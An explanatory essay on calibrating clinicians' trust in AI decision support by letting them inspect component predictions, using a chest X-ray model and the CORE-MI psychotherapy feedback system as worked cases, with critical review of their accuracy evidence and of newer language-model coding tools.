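# Calibrating clinicians' trust in AI decision support through the predictions beneath the advice

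## Layered predictions, trust and reliance in clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient to help them prevent, diagnose or treat disease. It ranges from simple alerts about drug interactions to machine-learning models that analyze X-rays or estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Some of the software's advice is wrong, and the clinician makes the decision and is responsible for it.

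Decision support systems often derive their advice from smaller predictions. One program transcribes a conversation, labels each sentence and turns the labels into a rating; another looks for abnormalities in an image and infers a disease from them. An interface can show clinicians only the final step or also let them inspect the earlier ones. Seeing how the system reached a recommendation may help them learn when to rely on it and when to disregard it.

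In 2016 the US Congress took certain decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on which software qualifies. One condition, which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reproduces, is that the software should enable a professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on that recommendation. A commentary in the National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how time-critical the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether such a review is possible. The condition covers whether the software makes review possible, not whether clinicians do the review or whether it improves their decisions.

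### How one prediction rests on others

*User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (Rong, Castner and colleagues, 2022) describes a chest X-ray model with about the simplest layered structure possible. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, $v$. A first layer, $\hat{a} = f_e(v)$, turns that list into probabilities for thirteen findings, such as lung opacity (an area of lung that looks whiter than it should), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or a fracture. A second stage, $\hat{y} = f_c(\hat{a})$, uses only these probabilities to classify the image as pneumonia, congestive heart failure or normal.

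Because the model must derive its diagnosis from the findings, changing a finding can change the diagnosis. Suppose the model gives lung opacity a score of 0.85 and predicts pneumonia, but the radiologist can see that the white patch is a fold of skin. She uses a slider to lower the score to 0.05, and the model may then change its diagnosis to "normal". Rong and colleagues designed their system to allow this kind of correction. It is a modest step towards contestability, which means that the people a system affects can challenge its predictions with evidence and argument.

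Each finding in this model is a component prediction, a lower-level output from which the system computes the higher-level one. Drill-down is the interface function that lets a user open a summary score or recommendation and inspect the component predictions and raw data beneath it, here the thirteen probabilities and the X-ray. CORE-MI, a feedback system for psychotherapists studied in *It's hard to argue with a computer* (Hirsch, Soma and Merced, 2018), has the same structure. Its components are utterance codes (labels for single units of speech, such as "open question"), from which the system computes a session score, a rating of the whole session.

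Accompanying evidence looks much like a component prediction on a screen, but the system did not use it to compute the prediction it appears beside. Imagine that the X-ray program also displayed a paragraph from a guideline on pneumonia and three old films from patients who turned out to have it. A radiologist might find these useful, and might even discover from them that the diagnosis is wrong, but deleting them would not change the program's diagnosis. The accuracy of accompanying evidence therefore doesn't indicate whether the system reasoned soundly. An error in a component prediction, by contrast, could have affected the answer.

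Component predictions also call for caution. Rong and colleagues call the findings "causal explanations", but the findings are causal only inside the model, where they produce the diagnosis. They also trained both stages together, with equal weight on the penalties for wrong findings and wrong diagnoses. The number beside "lung opacity" is therefore optimized both to match a label and to help produce the correct diagnosis, so it may not correspond exactly to what a radiologist means by the term.

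The findings were not especially accurate either. Their area under the curve was 0.67, where chance is 0.5. This means that, given one film with a finding and one without, the model would rank the pair correctly about two times in three. The final diagnosis was right in 74.1% of cases, so a radiologist who opened this layer would probably have seen many doubtful findings beneath correct diagnoses. The model was small and trained on a dataset of 1,083 images, and its results don't show how accurate current software is. But layers can mismatch in any system of this design, because the final stage can reach a right answer despite a wrong component or combine correct components into a wrong answer.

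### Trust and reliance

The standard vocabulary for trust and reliance comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the person's behaviour towards the system's advice, such as accepting, changing or rejecting it.

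People can over-rely on advice, accepting it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it, rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse, and give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

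People tend to rely on what they trust, but not always. Suppose two radiologists on a night shift have the same X-ray program. The first thinks highly of it but never opens it, because it takes a minute to load and she can read an ordinary film in less. The second thinks it mediocre, but at five in the morning, with forty films waiting and little confidence left in his own reading, he accepts whatever it reports. Anyone who judged their trust by their behaviour would wrongly conclude that he trusts the program and she doesn't.

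According to Lee and See's review, operators may trust a system but not use it because they lack the time to engage it or find the effort greater than the benefit. They tend to prefer manual control when they trust themselves more than the machine, and the automatic controller when their self-confidence is low. The review also reports that workload affects monitoring. In flight-simulation experiments, participants who had other tasks alongside monitoring a highly reliable system missed failures, and experienced pilots did no better. In a study where monitoring was the only task, operators caught almost all failures.

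The same ambiguity appears in real clinics. In 2022 Browne, Bakker and colleagues, in *Trust in Clinical AI*, cited a figure for BoneXpert, software that its makers developed to automate the rating of bone age from radiographs: 82% of the radiologists who use it still assess the radiographs themselves to some degree. That could be distrust. It could equally be the habit of a profession that holds its members responsible for what they sign, or a sensible division of labour with a tool they think well of. The percentage alone can't distinguish between these, and Browne and colleagues warn against inferring trust from any specific behaviour. (They also use "reliance" more narrowly, for asking a system for its recommendation, and call following the recommendation "compliance". The broader sense, which covers both, is more convenient here.)

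Rong and colleagues measured both trust and reliance, but with only five clinicians, who each received six X-rays with the model's output. The clinicians agreed with the model's diagnosis in 46.4% of cases, although the model was right on about three quarters of the images, and they rated their trust in it at 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Even if they agreed only when the model was right, they must have rejected correct diagnoses in more than a quarter of their judgements, while rating their trust slightly above neutral. Thirty readings can't establish much more than that the two measures may diverge. The study had no comparison group without the findings, so it can't show what effect opening them had. Its conclusion that clinicians over-relied on the findings is weaker still, because Rong and colleagues treated the lack of a statistically significant difference between the clinicians' slider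 settings and the model's as agreement. With so few readings, there would often be no significant difference whether or not the clinicians agreed with the model.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

If the goal is neither more trust nor less, designers need a way to describe good trust. Lee and See use three properties.

A person's trust in a system is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds this is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust.

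Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of a system's capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.

Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular component or aspect of the system. Lee and See divide it into functional and temporal specificity. Functional specificity means that a person trusts each function on its merits instead of holding one opinion about the whole system. Temporal specificity means that trust changes with the system's capability from moment to moment, or as the situation changes.

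Some invented numbers show how these differ. Suppose the X-ray program is right on 80 of 100 films. It gets 68 of the 70 films from the radiology suite right, but only 12 of the 30 from a portable machine at the bedside. A radiologist who expects the program to be right 80% of the time on any film has well-calibrated trust on average. If she has no other way of telling good advice from bad, she will accept all of it, including 20 wrong diagnoses. Her colleague expects the program to be right on 97% of suite films and 40% of bedside films. His trust is the same on average, but it has resolution and is specific to the situation. If he accepts the advice on suite films and reads the bedside films unaided, he accepts only 2 wrong diagnoses. He also gives up the program's 12 correct diagnoses on bedside films, and has to read all 30 of those films himself.

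The example also shows why over-reliance and overtrust are different faults. The first radiologist doesn't overtrust the program, but she over-relies on it in 20 cases because her overall opinion of it, though accurate, is too general to guide decisions about single films. Lee and See similarly note that relying on imperfect automation can be reasonable even though it will lead to some wrong outcomes. Ideally, person and machine together would do better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. This requires somebody to know which outputs to take from the person and which from the machine.

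Drill-down aims to make clinicians' trust more specific. A single score encourages one overall judgment of the program. With thirteen findings, a radiologist can trust the program on pleural effusion but doubt it on lung lesions, and so doubt any diagnosis that depends on a lesion. Similarly, Lee and See advise designers to reveal "intermediate results" in a form that operators can understand, and they suggest that highly specific trust may require specific information at each level of detail.

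People can trust one part of a system while distrusting another. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in other, similar ones. It is less clear how far this applies to layered predictions. Those controllers were functionally independent, whereas the thirteen findings in the X-ray model all come from one encoder, so a blurred film might spoil several at once. A user who loses faith in all thirteen after seeing two bad ones may be overreacting, or may understand the system well. Lee and See also report that people's trust in an automated system tends to reflect its worst behaviour, which makes it harder to trust each part separately.

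Clinicians already use AI for some tasks and not others. In *Psychotherapists at the Crossroads*, Kuang interviewed 18 psychotherapists who commonly used AI for low-stakes administrative work and kept it out of high-risk clinical applications. This is a coarse form of functional specificity because it distinguishes between whole tasks, which the therapists could do by considering the stakes alone. Drill-down requires users to distinguish between parts of a single output, using evidence about how well each part performs.

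### Judging one case and learning across cases

There are two quite different things that a clinician might learn by opening the lower levels.

One question is whether this particular prediction is right. The radiologist opens the pneumonia diagnosis and finds that it rests on an opacity. She looks at the film, sees a skin fold instead, and rejects the diagnosis. This is verification, or establishing whether a piece of advice is correct. It is easily confused with learning how the system produced the advice, because the same screen may serve both purposes. A radiologist could understand that the program inferred pneumonia from an opacity and still not know whether the opacity is there. Drill-down helps with verification only if she can judge the component more reliably or more quickly than the diagnosis itself, and only if the component matters enough to the result.

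Clinicians can also learn which kinds of case the system tends to fail on. After some weeks, the radiologist notices that the program keeps mistaking skin folds for opacities on bedside films. From then on, she can discount a pneumonia diagnosis on such a film before checking the predictions beneath it. Her trust in the program has changed, which need not happen when she catches a single error. Lee and See describe trust as a substitute for supervision where direct observation is impractical. Verification is direct observation, so a clinician needs calibrated trust mainly for the outputs she can't fully check.

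Learning across cases is more demanding because the errors must follow a pattern, the clinician must see enough of them and find out that they were errors, and something visible in a new case must mark it as the kind in which the system errs. Lee and See's review offers some evidence that people can learn this way when those conditions hold. Small faults with unpredictable results damaged operators' trust more than large constant ones did, and people continued to rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Pilots who knew that a display predicting the paths of other aircraft was not fully reliable divided their attention better between its predictions and the raw data. Training air traffic controllers on the situations in which their decision aids were less reliable made their trust more appropriate. But these pilots and controllers had been told about the unreliability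 or trained on it, while a clinician with a drill-down function has the harder task of working it out from individual cases.

One experiment seldom tests both whether the lower levels help with individual cases and what clinicians learn over months. If each participant reads a couple of dozen cases in an afternoon and never hears which answers were right, the results can show whether the lower levels helped with those cases, but very little about what the participants would have learned in six months. Usage records from a clinic cover the longer period, but often lack a reliable account of which advice was correct.

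Lee and See give two reasons to doubt that making the lower levels available will be enough. First, detail can persuade people without informing them. In one study they cite, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. Second, people monitor automation less often when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. If clinicians have to open the lower levels themselves, those who most overtrust the system are the least likely to look.

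## A worked case: automated feedback for psychotherapists

Motivational interviewing is a form of psychotherapy in which the therapist helps clients change a behaviour, often drinking or drug use, by working through their mixed feelings about changing it. Therapists try to ask open questions, reflect back what clients say, and avoid confrontation and unrequested advice. They tend to lose these skills without regular feedback, which is expensive. *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* (Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that a human rater needs about three months of training and supervision, and then up to two hours to code a 20-minute session. As a result, nobody rates the vast majority of sessions.

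Researchers at four US universities built CORE-MI, the Counselor Observer Ratings Expert for Motivational Interviewing, to do this rating automatically. The therapist records a session, and the system returns a transcript, a label for each thing the therapist said, and a set of scores.

Several of these researchers have a financial interest in the technology. Tanana, Hirsch, Imel, Atkins and Narayanan co-founded Lyssn, a company that makes tools for training and supervising therapists, and hold equity in it, as does their colleague Lord. Some of the founders co-wrote the papers reporting the technical evaluation, the usability study and the interviews described below.

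### From the recording to the transcript

Flemotomos and colleagues evaluated CORE-MI on recordings that a university counselling centre made between September 2017 and March 2020. The speech and text models date from the same period, so their error rates are not a guide to current software, but they are still useful because they cover nearly every layer of one system. Human coders rated 188 of the sessions, and most of the results below come from two test sets of 20 and 92 sessions.

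The system first separates speech from silence and background noise, then groups the speech into two voices. The combined error rate for these steps was 21.0% in the smaller test set and 17.7% in the larger. More than half of that error was silence or noise that the system classified as speech. On average, the system attributed speech to the wrong voice 6.9% of the time in the smaller set and 7.8% in the larger, but in a few sessions this exceeded 45%, which is close to what random assignment between two voices would give.

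Speech recognition then turns the sound into words. Its word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words, divided by the number of words in a human transcript. In the full pipeline, the rate was 38.1% in the smaller test set and 31.6% in the larger. Using speech segments derived from the human transcripts lowered the rates by only about one percentage point, so the earlier steps added little to the errors. Flemotomos and colleagues point out that fillers such as "uh-huh" inflate these rates, and that some words matter more than others for coding.

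Next, the system decides which voice belongs to the therapist. It compares each speaker's words with two language models, one for therapists and one for clients, and picks the role whose model assigns the words a higher probability. This worked for every test session when the voices were correctly separated. With automatic separation, it failed in seven of the 92 sessions in the larger set. In those seven, an average of 42.5% of the speech was attributed to the wrong voice. When this happens, the system may grade the client's sentences as if the therapist had said them.

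To catch failures like these, CORE-MI checks the recording before it goes further. It shows an error message instead of a report in any of four cases:

- The recording is shorter than a minute or longer than five hours.
- Less than a quarter of it contains speech.
- The average stretch of speech lasts more than 20 seconds.
- One of the two speakers accounts for less than 10% of the talking.

Of 5,097 recordings, 4,268 (84%) passed the checks. Some of the rest weren't therapy sessions, because a therapist had pressed the button by mistake. In the two test sets, the checks rejected 16 of 112 real sessions, each because one speaker seemed to have said too little.

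### The utterance codes

The system divides the therapist's speech into utterances, each roughly one thought, and a neural network gives each utterance one of nine codes. Flemotomos and colleagues report an F1 score for each code, which combines precision and recall. For the code "open question", precision is the share of the system's "open question" labels that are right, and recall is the share of real open questions that the system finds. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high.

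The table also gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between human coders. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It is based on 14 sessions and compares how often each coder used a code in a session, not whether they applied it to the same utterances.

| Code | Example or content | Agreement between humans (alpha) | F1, 20 sessions | F1, 92 sessions |
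|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitate | "Uh huh" | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Open question | "Tell me about your family" | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Closed question | "How often did you go to that bar?" | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Giving information | Facts, and also small talk | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Complex reflection | Restates the client's words and adds meaning | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Simple reflection | Restates the client's words | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
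| Structure | "Now I'd like to switch gears" | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Affirmation and support | Praise, sympathy, stressing the client's control | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Advice and confrontation | Advising, directing, warning, confronting | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The system recognized questions fairly well and reflections poorly. Human coders also disagreed about reflections, so when a therapist disputes a "simple reflection" label, two trained coders might disagree about it too. The human coders agreed reasonably well about advice and confrontation, but the system usually failed to recognize them, partly because it had few examples to learn from.

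All these F1 scores come from human transcripts. The full pipeline divides speech into utterances differently from the human coders, and the two sets can't be matched one to one, so Flemotomos and colleagues compared how often each code occurred per session. The average rank correlation between the system's counts and the human counts was 0.45, or 0.57 without the sessions that failed the quality checks. However, counts can agree even when the labels are on the wrong utterances. A therapist could open a single code in the working system, but the evaluation had measured the accuracy of individual codes only under the better conditions of human transcripts.

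"Facilitate" had the highest F1 of the nine codes on human transcripts, but in the full pipeline it was the only one whose counts did not correlate significantly with the human counts. The speech steps often lost one-word turns before the coding network could label them. Someone checking the codes would have to listen to the recording to notice, because the lost turns are also missing from the pipeline's transcript.

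### Which scores depend on the codes

CORE-MI calculates several numbers in its report directly from the codes, including the ratio of reflections to questions. If $R$ utterances are coded as reflections and $Q$ as questions, the ratio is $R/Q$.

Suppose the system finds 12 reflections and 12 questions, which gives a ratio of 1.0. The therapist opens the codes, plays the recording, and hears that three of the "reflections" were really questions. She had said "You've been drinking every night" with a rising voice, and the coding network works only from text. The correct ratio is

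$$\frac{12-3}{12+3} = \frac{9}{15} = 0.6.$$

Three wrong codes out of 24 changed the ratio a good deal because each one added a reflection and removed a question. If the three utterances had been pieces of information rather than questions, the correct ratio would be 9/12, or 0.75. Errors can also cancel out. If three reflections were really questions and three questions were really reflections, the ratio of 1.0 would be correct even though a quarter of the codes were wrong.

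Some of the system's most common mistakes do not affect the ratio. Flemotomos and colleagues found that it confused open with closed questions, and simple with complex reflections. These mistakes leave $R$ and $Q$ unchanged, but they alter two other scores in the report, the percentage of questions that are open and the percentage of reflections that are complex. A therapist who checks the codes therefore needs to know which score she is checking, because the same wrong label can have no effect on one score and seriously distort another.

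If the report works as Flemotomos and colleagues describe it, the therapist can't check the percentage of complex reflections in the summary, because the session timeline doesn't show which reflections the system counted as complex. The researchers gave simple and complex reflections a single label on the timeline because the system was so poor at telling them apart.

The measure of adherence to motivational interviewing has a similar problem. It is meant to reflect the share of utterances in which the therapist used techniques that fit the method, and the paper's examples include giving advice with the client's permission. But the nine codes group this with advice given without permission, confrontation and warnings, so a network that assigns only these codes can't separate the two kinds of advice.

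Empathy works differently. CORE-MI predicts it, along with five other session scores, from the words of the session and doesn't use the codes. It counts the words and short phrases that occur, gives less weight to those that are common across sessions, and feeds the results to a regression model. For empathy the model is linear, so the prediction has the form

$$\hat{e} = b + \sum_j w_j x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the weighted frequency of a word or phrase, $w_j$ is how much the model has learned to add or subtract for it, and $b$ is a constant. No utterance code appears in the formula.

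Opening the codes therefore shows what the reflection-to-question ratio is based on, but not the empathy score. Suppose a therapist gets a low empathy score and finds that the system has labelled several of her best reflections as questions. She might reasonably think the mislabelling explains the score, but correcting the labels would not change it. The codes are component predictions for the ratio but only accompanying evidence for empathy, although they look the same on the screen. CORE-MI thus shares only part of its structure with the chest X-ray model of Rong and colleagues, in which every diagnosis is based entirely on the thirteen findings.

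The codes and the empathy score both depend on the transcript, but its errors affect them differently. If the system mistook the client for the therapist, most of its codes would describe the wrong person. The empathy score would probably change very little, because the empathy model uses both speakers' words to represent the session as a whole. Since that model is linear, the designers could have let therapists drill down from the score to the phrases that raised or lowered it, but the report described in the evaluation doesn't include this feature.

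### How accurate the session scores were

Flemotomos and colleagues compared the six session scores with human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. They trained the models on part of the 188 coded sessions and tested them on the rest, in rotation. These are the results for the full pipeline:

| Session score | Exactly right | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 58.0% | 85.1% |
| Acceptance | 45.7% | 75.5% |
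| Autonomy support | 45.1% | 84.0% |
| Direction | 38.9% | 69.7% |
| Collaboration | 34.6% | 61.2% |
| Evocation (drawing out the client's own reasons for change) | 33.5% | 67.1% |

The figures in the right-hand column make the system look more accurate than it is. The researchers merged ratings of 1 and 2 because so few sessions received a 1, and the system's predictions for most of the scores clustered above 3. A program that gave every session a 4 would be within one point of the human rating for every session rated 3, 4 or 5.

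Transcription errors made the empathy score only slightly less accurate. The score exactly matched the human rating in 58.6% of sessions with human transcripts and 58.0% with automatic ones, even though the speech recognizer got about a third of the words wrong. Accuracy fell more for evocation and collaboration. A therapist would be wrong to conclude from a garbled transcript that the empathy score is worthless, though she might still be right to doubt it because it matched the human rating in fewer than six sessions out of ten.

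The report also gives an overall fidelity score out of 12, with up to two points for each of six measures. Four come from the codes: the reflection-to-question ratio, the percentage of open questions, the percentage of complex reflections, and adherence. The other two are empathy and "MI spirit", which is the average of evocation, collaboration and autonomy support. A therapist who opened the codes could therefore check the basis for at most eight of the twelve points, and in practice fewer because of the merged labels. If the benchmark for the first point on the ratio were 1.0, the correction in the example above would lower her score by one point.

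An earlier article, Northeastern University's *How good is your therapist?* (2018), put the model's accuracy at about 90% compared with a human expert, with no indication of what the percentage measured. None of the six session scores reached that level in the later evaluation, even with a one-point allowance. The earlier number may come from different sessions, an easier task or another version of the system. Still, a therapist who had heard only "90%" would have expected most of the scores in her report to be far more accurate than they were.

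### Automated coding with language models

Researchers now use large language models for the same work. In *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts*, Ali, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models divide transcripts into utterances and assign each one a broad code, then a narrower one. For counsellors' utterances, the broad codes were right 82% of the time and the narrow ones 68%. For clients' utterances, the figures were 88% and 76%.

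That is probably better than CORE-MI, but the figures aren't directly comparable. CORE-MI's overall F1 of about 0.52 is the plain average of the scores for the nine codes, so rare codes count as much as common ones, whereas overall accuracy gives more weight to common codes. About a third of the utterances in CORE-MI's training sessions from the counselling centre were "facilitate", which is easy to recognize in a good transcript. A system can therefore achieve respectable accuracy on such data while failing at the rare codes. The coding schemes and the sessions also differ. The drop from 82% to 68% suggests that the finer distinctions are still difficult.

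Ali and colleagues also used their codes to predict the quality of whole sessions in a widely used set of transcripts, and were right 87% of the time. These session ratings are built from the codes, unlike CORE-MI's empathy score. Across 106 transcripts, the trend over a session in how much clients spoke for or against change correlated with a treatment outcome a week later ($r = 0.28$, or about 8% of the variation in outcomes). This is real but weak evidence that the codes capture something clinically important.

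*Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment in Motivational Interviewing* (Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores whole transcripts instead of coding each utterance. One language model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including empathy, partnership and evocation. Its scores agreed closely with the consensus of 16 human raters, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96 (1 is perfect agreement). Agreement among the individual raters was 0.87.

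This does not establish that the evaluator scores therapy almost perfectly, for several reasons. The human comparison used only ten selected motivational interviewing transcripts. Thirteen of the 16 raters came from Prolific, an online service for recruiting research participants, and the other three were physicians with experience of the method. Agreeing with the average of 16 people is also easier than agreeing with any one of them, because their individual quirks cancel out. Most of the other tests used synthetic conversations between two language models, one playing a patient and the other a novice, intermediate or expert therapist. The novices averaged 1.18 and the experts 3.57, so the evaluator had to distinguish between performances that the researchers had deliberately made very different.

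The system also sorted 133 real demonstration transcripts into high and low quality with 91.7% accuracy. Kamaleddin and colleagues call the quality labels coarse because they come from the context of the original videos, not from expert ratings of the sessions. Accuracy also depends on how the labels are distributed. If four in five transcripts were labeled high quality, a program that labeled every transcript "high" would be right 80% of the time.

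After the first model has assigned the scores, a second model receives the transcript, the criteria and the scores, and writes an explanation and recommendations for each criterion. The explanation refers to the transcript and may be useful to a trainee. But the scoring model never used it, so in a drill-down it is accompanying evidence, even though it reads like the reason for the score. Kamaleddin and colleagues checked whether the scores, explanations and recommendations were consistent with one another. An explanation written to fit a score would normally be consistent with it whether or not the score was right.

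Both of these newer systems start from written transcripts, so their results don't show how often a current system would confuse the speakers or drop a short reply when working from audio.

### Contestability as planned and as built

The designers of CORE-MI had considered how therapists might dispute its predictions well before the evaluation. *Designing Contestability*, a short 2017 design paper by Hirsch, Merced and colleagues, used the system as its example. They wanted therapists to be able to trace a score down through the codes to the transcript. The interface would display confidence scores so that users could see which predictions were doubtful, and the report would update at once if a therapist corrected an error. They also worried that this openness could undermine users' confidence in the system by making its inaccuracies visible.

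In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan argue for contestability in professional work generally, with lawyers' document-review software as their main case. They treat transparency as access to information about a system, and explainability as a way for users to understand its decisions. Professionals can have both and still receive a system's output passively, so Kluttz and colleagues want designs that keep them engaged with the output while they use the system. They note that some US privacy laws already combine access with a power to act, by letting people see the records held about them and have those records corrected.

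They also distinguish predictions that anyone can check, such as whether the admission logs show that a patient returned to hospital within thirty days, from those that take expertise to judge, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. CORE-MI makes both kinds. If the transcript has "drink" where the client said "think", anyone can confirm the error by listening to the recording. If the system gives a session 3 for empathy and the therapist thinks it deserves 4, the recording can't settle the disagreement, and human coders' exact ratings of empathy agreed only moderately (alpha of 0.53). Correcting the system is enough for the transcription error, but for the empathy score the therapist needs someone who will listen to her argument.

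By 2021 the team had built much of the tracing. In the version that Flemotomos and colleagues describe, therapists can search the transcript, play the recording, and hover over any of their turns on a timeline to see its text and code. The researchers say they chose a chain of separate steps, instead of one model that goes straight from sound to score, partly to make this possible. They add that the design makes the system more interpretable and therefore increases clinicians' trust in it, but they didn't measure either effect.

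CORE-MI uses its quality checks to decide whether to issue a report, and the paper does not describe showing confidence levels next to individual codes or scores. A therapist whose recording narrowly passes gets a report that looks the same as one based on a perfect recording. The checks also cover only the recording, speech detection and speaker separation. Flemotomos and colleagues planned to add quality measures based on the later steps, and to send uncertain passages to human coders, whose labels could then improve the models.

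There is no sign that users were ever able to make corrections, and the instant correction in the 2017 design may never have been released. The 2021 version lets therapists write notes and attach comments to particular moments or utterances, but the paper doesn't describe any way to edit the transcript or change a code. *Improving the quality of counseling and clinical supervision in opioid treatment programs* describes a later platform for supervising counsellors in addiction treatment, which also offers machine transcripts and scores. Users can comment on the whole session or on a point in the recording. A therapist could use either kind of comment to object, and a supervisor might act on the objection, but the comment doesn't change the score.

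It would also have been harder to build than it sounds. If a therapist changed a code, the system could update the reflection-to-question ratio immediately, since that takes one division. But the empathy score would stay the same, and she might well think the system had ignored her. To change that score, she would have to edit the transcript and run the model again, and even then a few words among the thousands in a 50-minute session would rarely matter.

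### What counsellors thought of it in 2018

The main evidence on how therapists responded to CORE-MI comes from one group of 21 counsellors, ten novices and eleven with experience. *Design feasibility of an automated, machine-learning based feedback system for motivational interviewing* (Imel, Pace and colleagues, 2019) reports that each held a ten-minute session with a standardized patient, an actor playing a client, and then read the system's feedback on a website. All of them found the system easy to use. Of those who answered, 83% thought the feedback was consistent with their own view of their performance, and 90% said they were likely to use the system in practice. An abstract in the 2017 *Proceedings of the 4th Biennial Conference of the Society for Implementation Research* gives similar results for what seems to be an earlier count of the same pilot, with 17 of 20 clinicians calling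 the feedback representative of their performance.

Hirsch and colleagues interviewed the 21 counsellors about the reports. Ten described the layout as clean and simple, though some had trouble interpreting the measures. The reports led 18 counsellors to reflect on their use of particular techniques, and seven to mention areas where they could improve. All 21 thought CORE-MI could be useful for feedback and supervision, especially as a starting point for conversations between trainees and supervisors. Four worried that employers might misuse it.

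Novice counsellors seemed willing to accept the scores because they saw them as objective, while experienced counsellors were more likely to question scores that didn't match their own impression of the session. One participant's remark that it is hard to argue with a computer gave the paper its title.

The interviews can't show that the novices over-relied on the system or that the experienced counsellors had better-calibrated trust, because nobody reports having compared the counsellors' reactions with an independent rating of their sessions. A novice who accepted a score was relying on the system appropriately if the score was correct, and an experienced counsellor who rejected a low score may have spotted an error or may have been defending her opinion of herself. For the same reason, the fact that 83% found the feedback consistent with their own view doesn't show that either the system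 or the counsellors were right.

The counsellors' trust may also have had little to do with CORE-MI itself. According to Northeastern University, they expressed a high degree of trust in the model, which Hirsch attributed to wide news coverage of advances in AI and a generally positive public view of the technology. Trust based on the general reputation of AI can't reflect that the system codes open questions well and simple reflections badly. Hirsch warned that the system was fallible and encouraged therapists to speak up when they disagreed with it. Flemotomos and colleagues recommend training users in what the scores mean, and worry that new therapists may find machine learning attractive without knowing how it arrives at their ratings.

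The 2021 error rates don't fill the gap either, because they may not apply to the system these counsellors used. The conference abstract describes algorithms that used both the words and features of the voice, such as how aroused the speaker sounded. The version that Flemotomos and colleagues tested predicted the codes and scores from text alone. They also tested it on real sessions of about 50 minutes, whereas the counsellors did ten-minute exercises with an actor.

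The study also did not isolate the effect of access to the lower levels, because every counsellor had it and no group received only the summary scores. A later outside review, *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health*, describes the research on Lyssn's performance monitoring up to that point as focused on development, proof of concept and acceptability.

The counsellors each received only one report, so they couldn't have learned which of the system's predictions to trust. They said they wanted to follow their performance over time. A study that gave them reports for several months and had human coders rate the same sessions could have tested whether they came to doubt the weak codes more than the strong ones.

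## When checking the evidence can tell a right prediction from a wrong one

Checking the predictions and evidence beneath a system's advice helps a clinician judge a particular case only if what she finds tends to differ when the advice is wrong. If the evidence behind wrong scores is as convincing as the evidence behind right ones, she can't tell them apart even by reading all of it carefully.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. Many earlier experiments had added explanations to AI advice, and in most of them the person and the AI together did no better than the AI alone. The claim covers single decisions in which an AI advises and a person decides. Fok and Weld accept that explanations may have other uses, such as finding faults in a model before its release.

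### Mazes and film reviews

Suppose someone has to decide whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and an AI answers "yes". With only that answer, she must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws its route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This takes far less time than solving the maze.

Now suppose the AI has to decide whether a film review is positive. It answers "yes" and highlights the sentences that influenced it most, which praise the special effects and the theme. These sentences are in the review and are positive, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Someone who checked only the highlights would confirm a wrong answer. To catch the error, she would have to read the whole review, which is the task she wanted help with.

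Highlighting can work well for other questions. For example, a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia saying that Einstein was born in Ulm settles where he was born. An utterance code is closer to the birthplace example, because a therapist can play four seconds of the recording and hear whether she asked a question. A session score is closer to the film review, because a session can contain ten genuine reflections and still be cold overall.

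Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed verification and whether the team outperformed both the person and the AI:

| Explanation | Team did better than either alone | Unclear | Team did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Did not allow verification | 0 | 3 | 21 |

In the three unclear cases, the team outperformed both, but also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The 21 failures include a study of sepsis treatment in which clinicians saw how much each feature of the patient's data had contributed to the recommendation.

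The pattern may partly reflect Fok and Weld's own judgement, because they sorted the studies after the results were published and had to decide whether each explanation "allows verification". They decided that written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long documents did not allow it in a study by Parrish and colleagues, where people did not benefit, but that interactive rationales for a similar task did allow it in a study by Bowman and colleagues, where people did benefit. They may be right, because follow-up questions can expose a bad argument, but someone influenced by the outcomes would have made the same choices. Five successes are also few, so later experiments matter more than the table.

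### Evidence that cannot settle the answer

Even in the maze, checking the evidence can confirm a prediction but can't refute it. A valid route proves that the exit is reachable, but a route that goes through a wall doesn't rule out another route. Similarly, if a program marks a fracture on an X-ray and the radiologist sees the break, she has confirmed the fracture. If she sees nothing at the mark, she knows this evidence is bad, but the patient may still have a fracture somewhere else.

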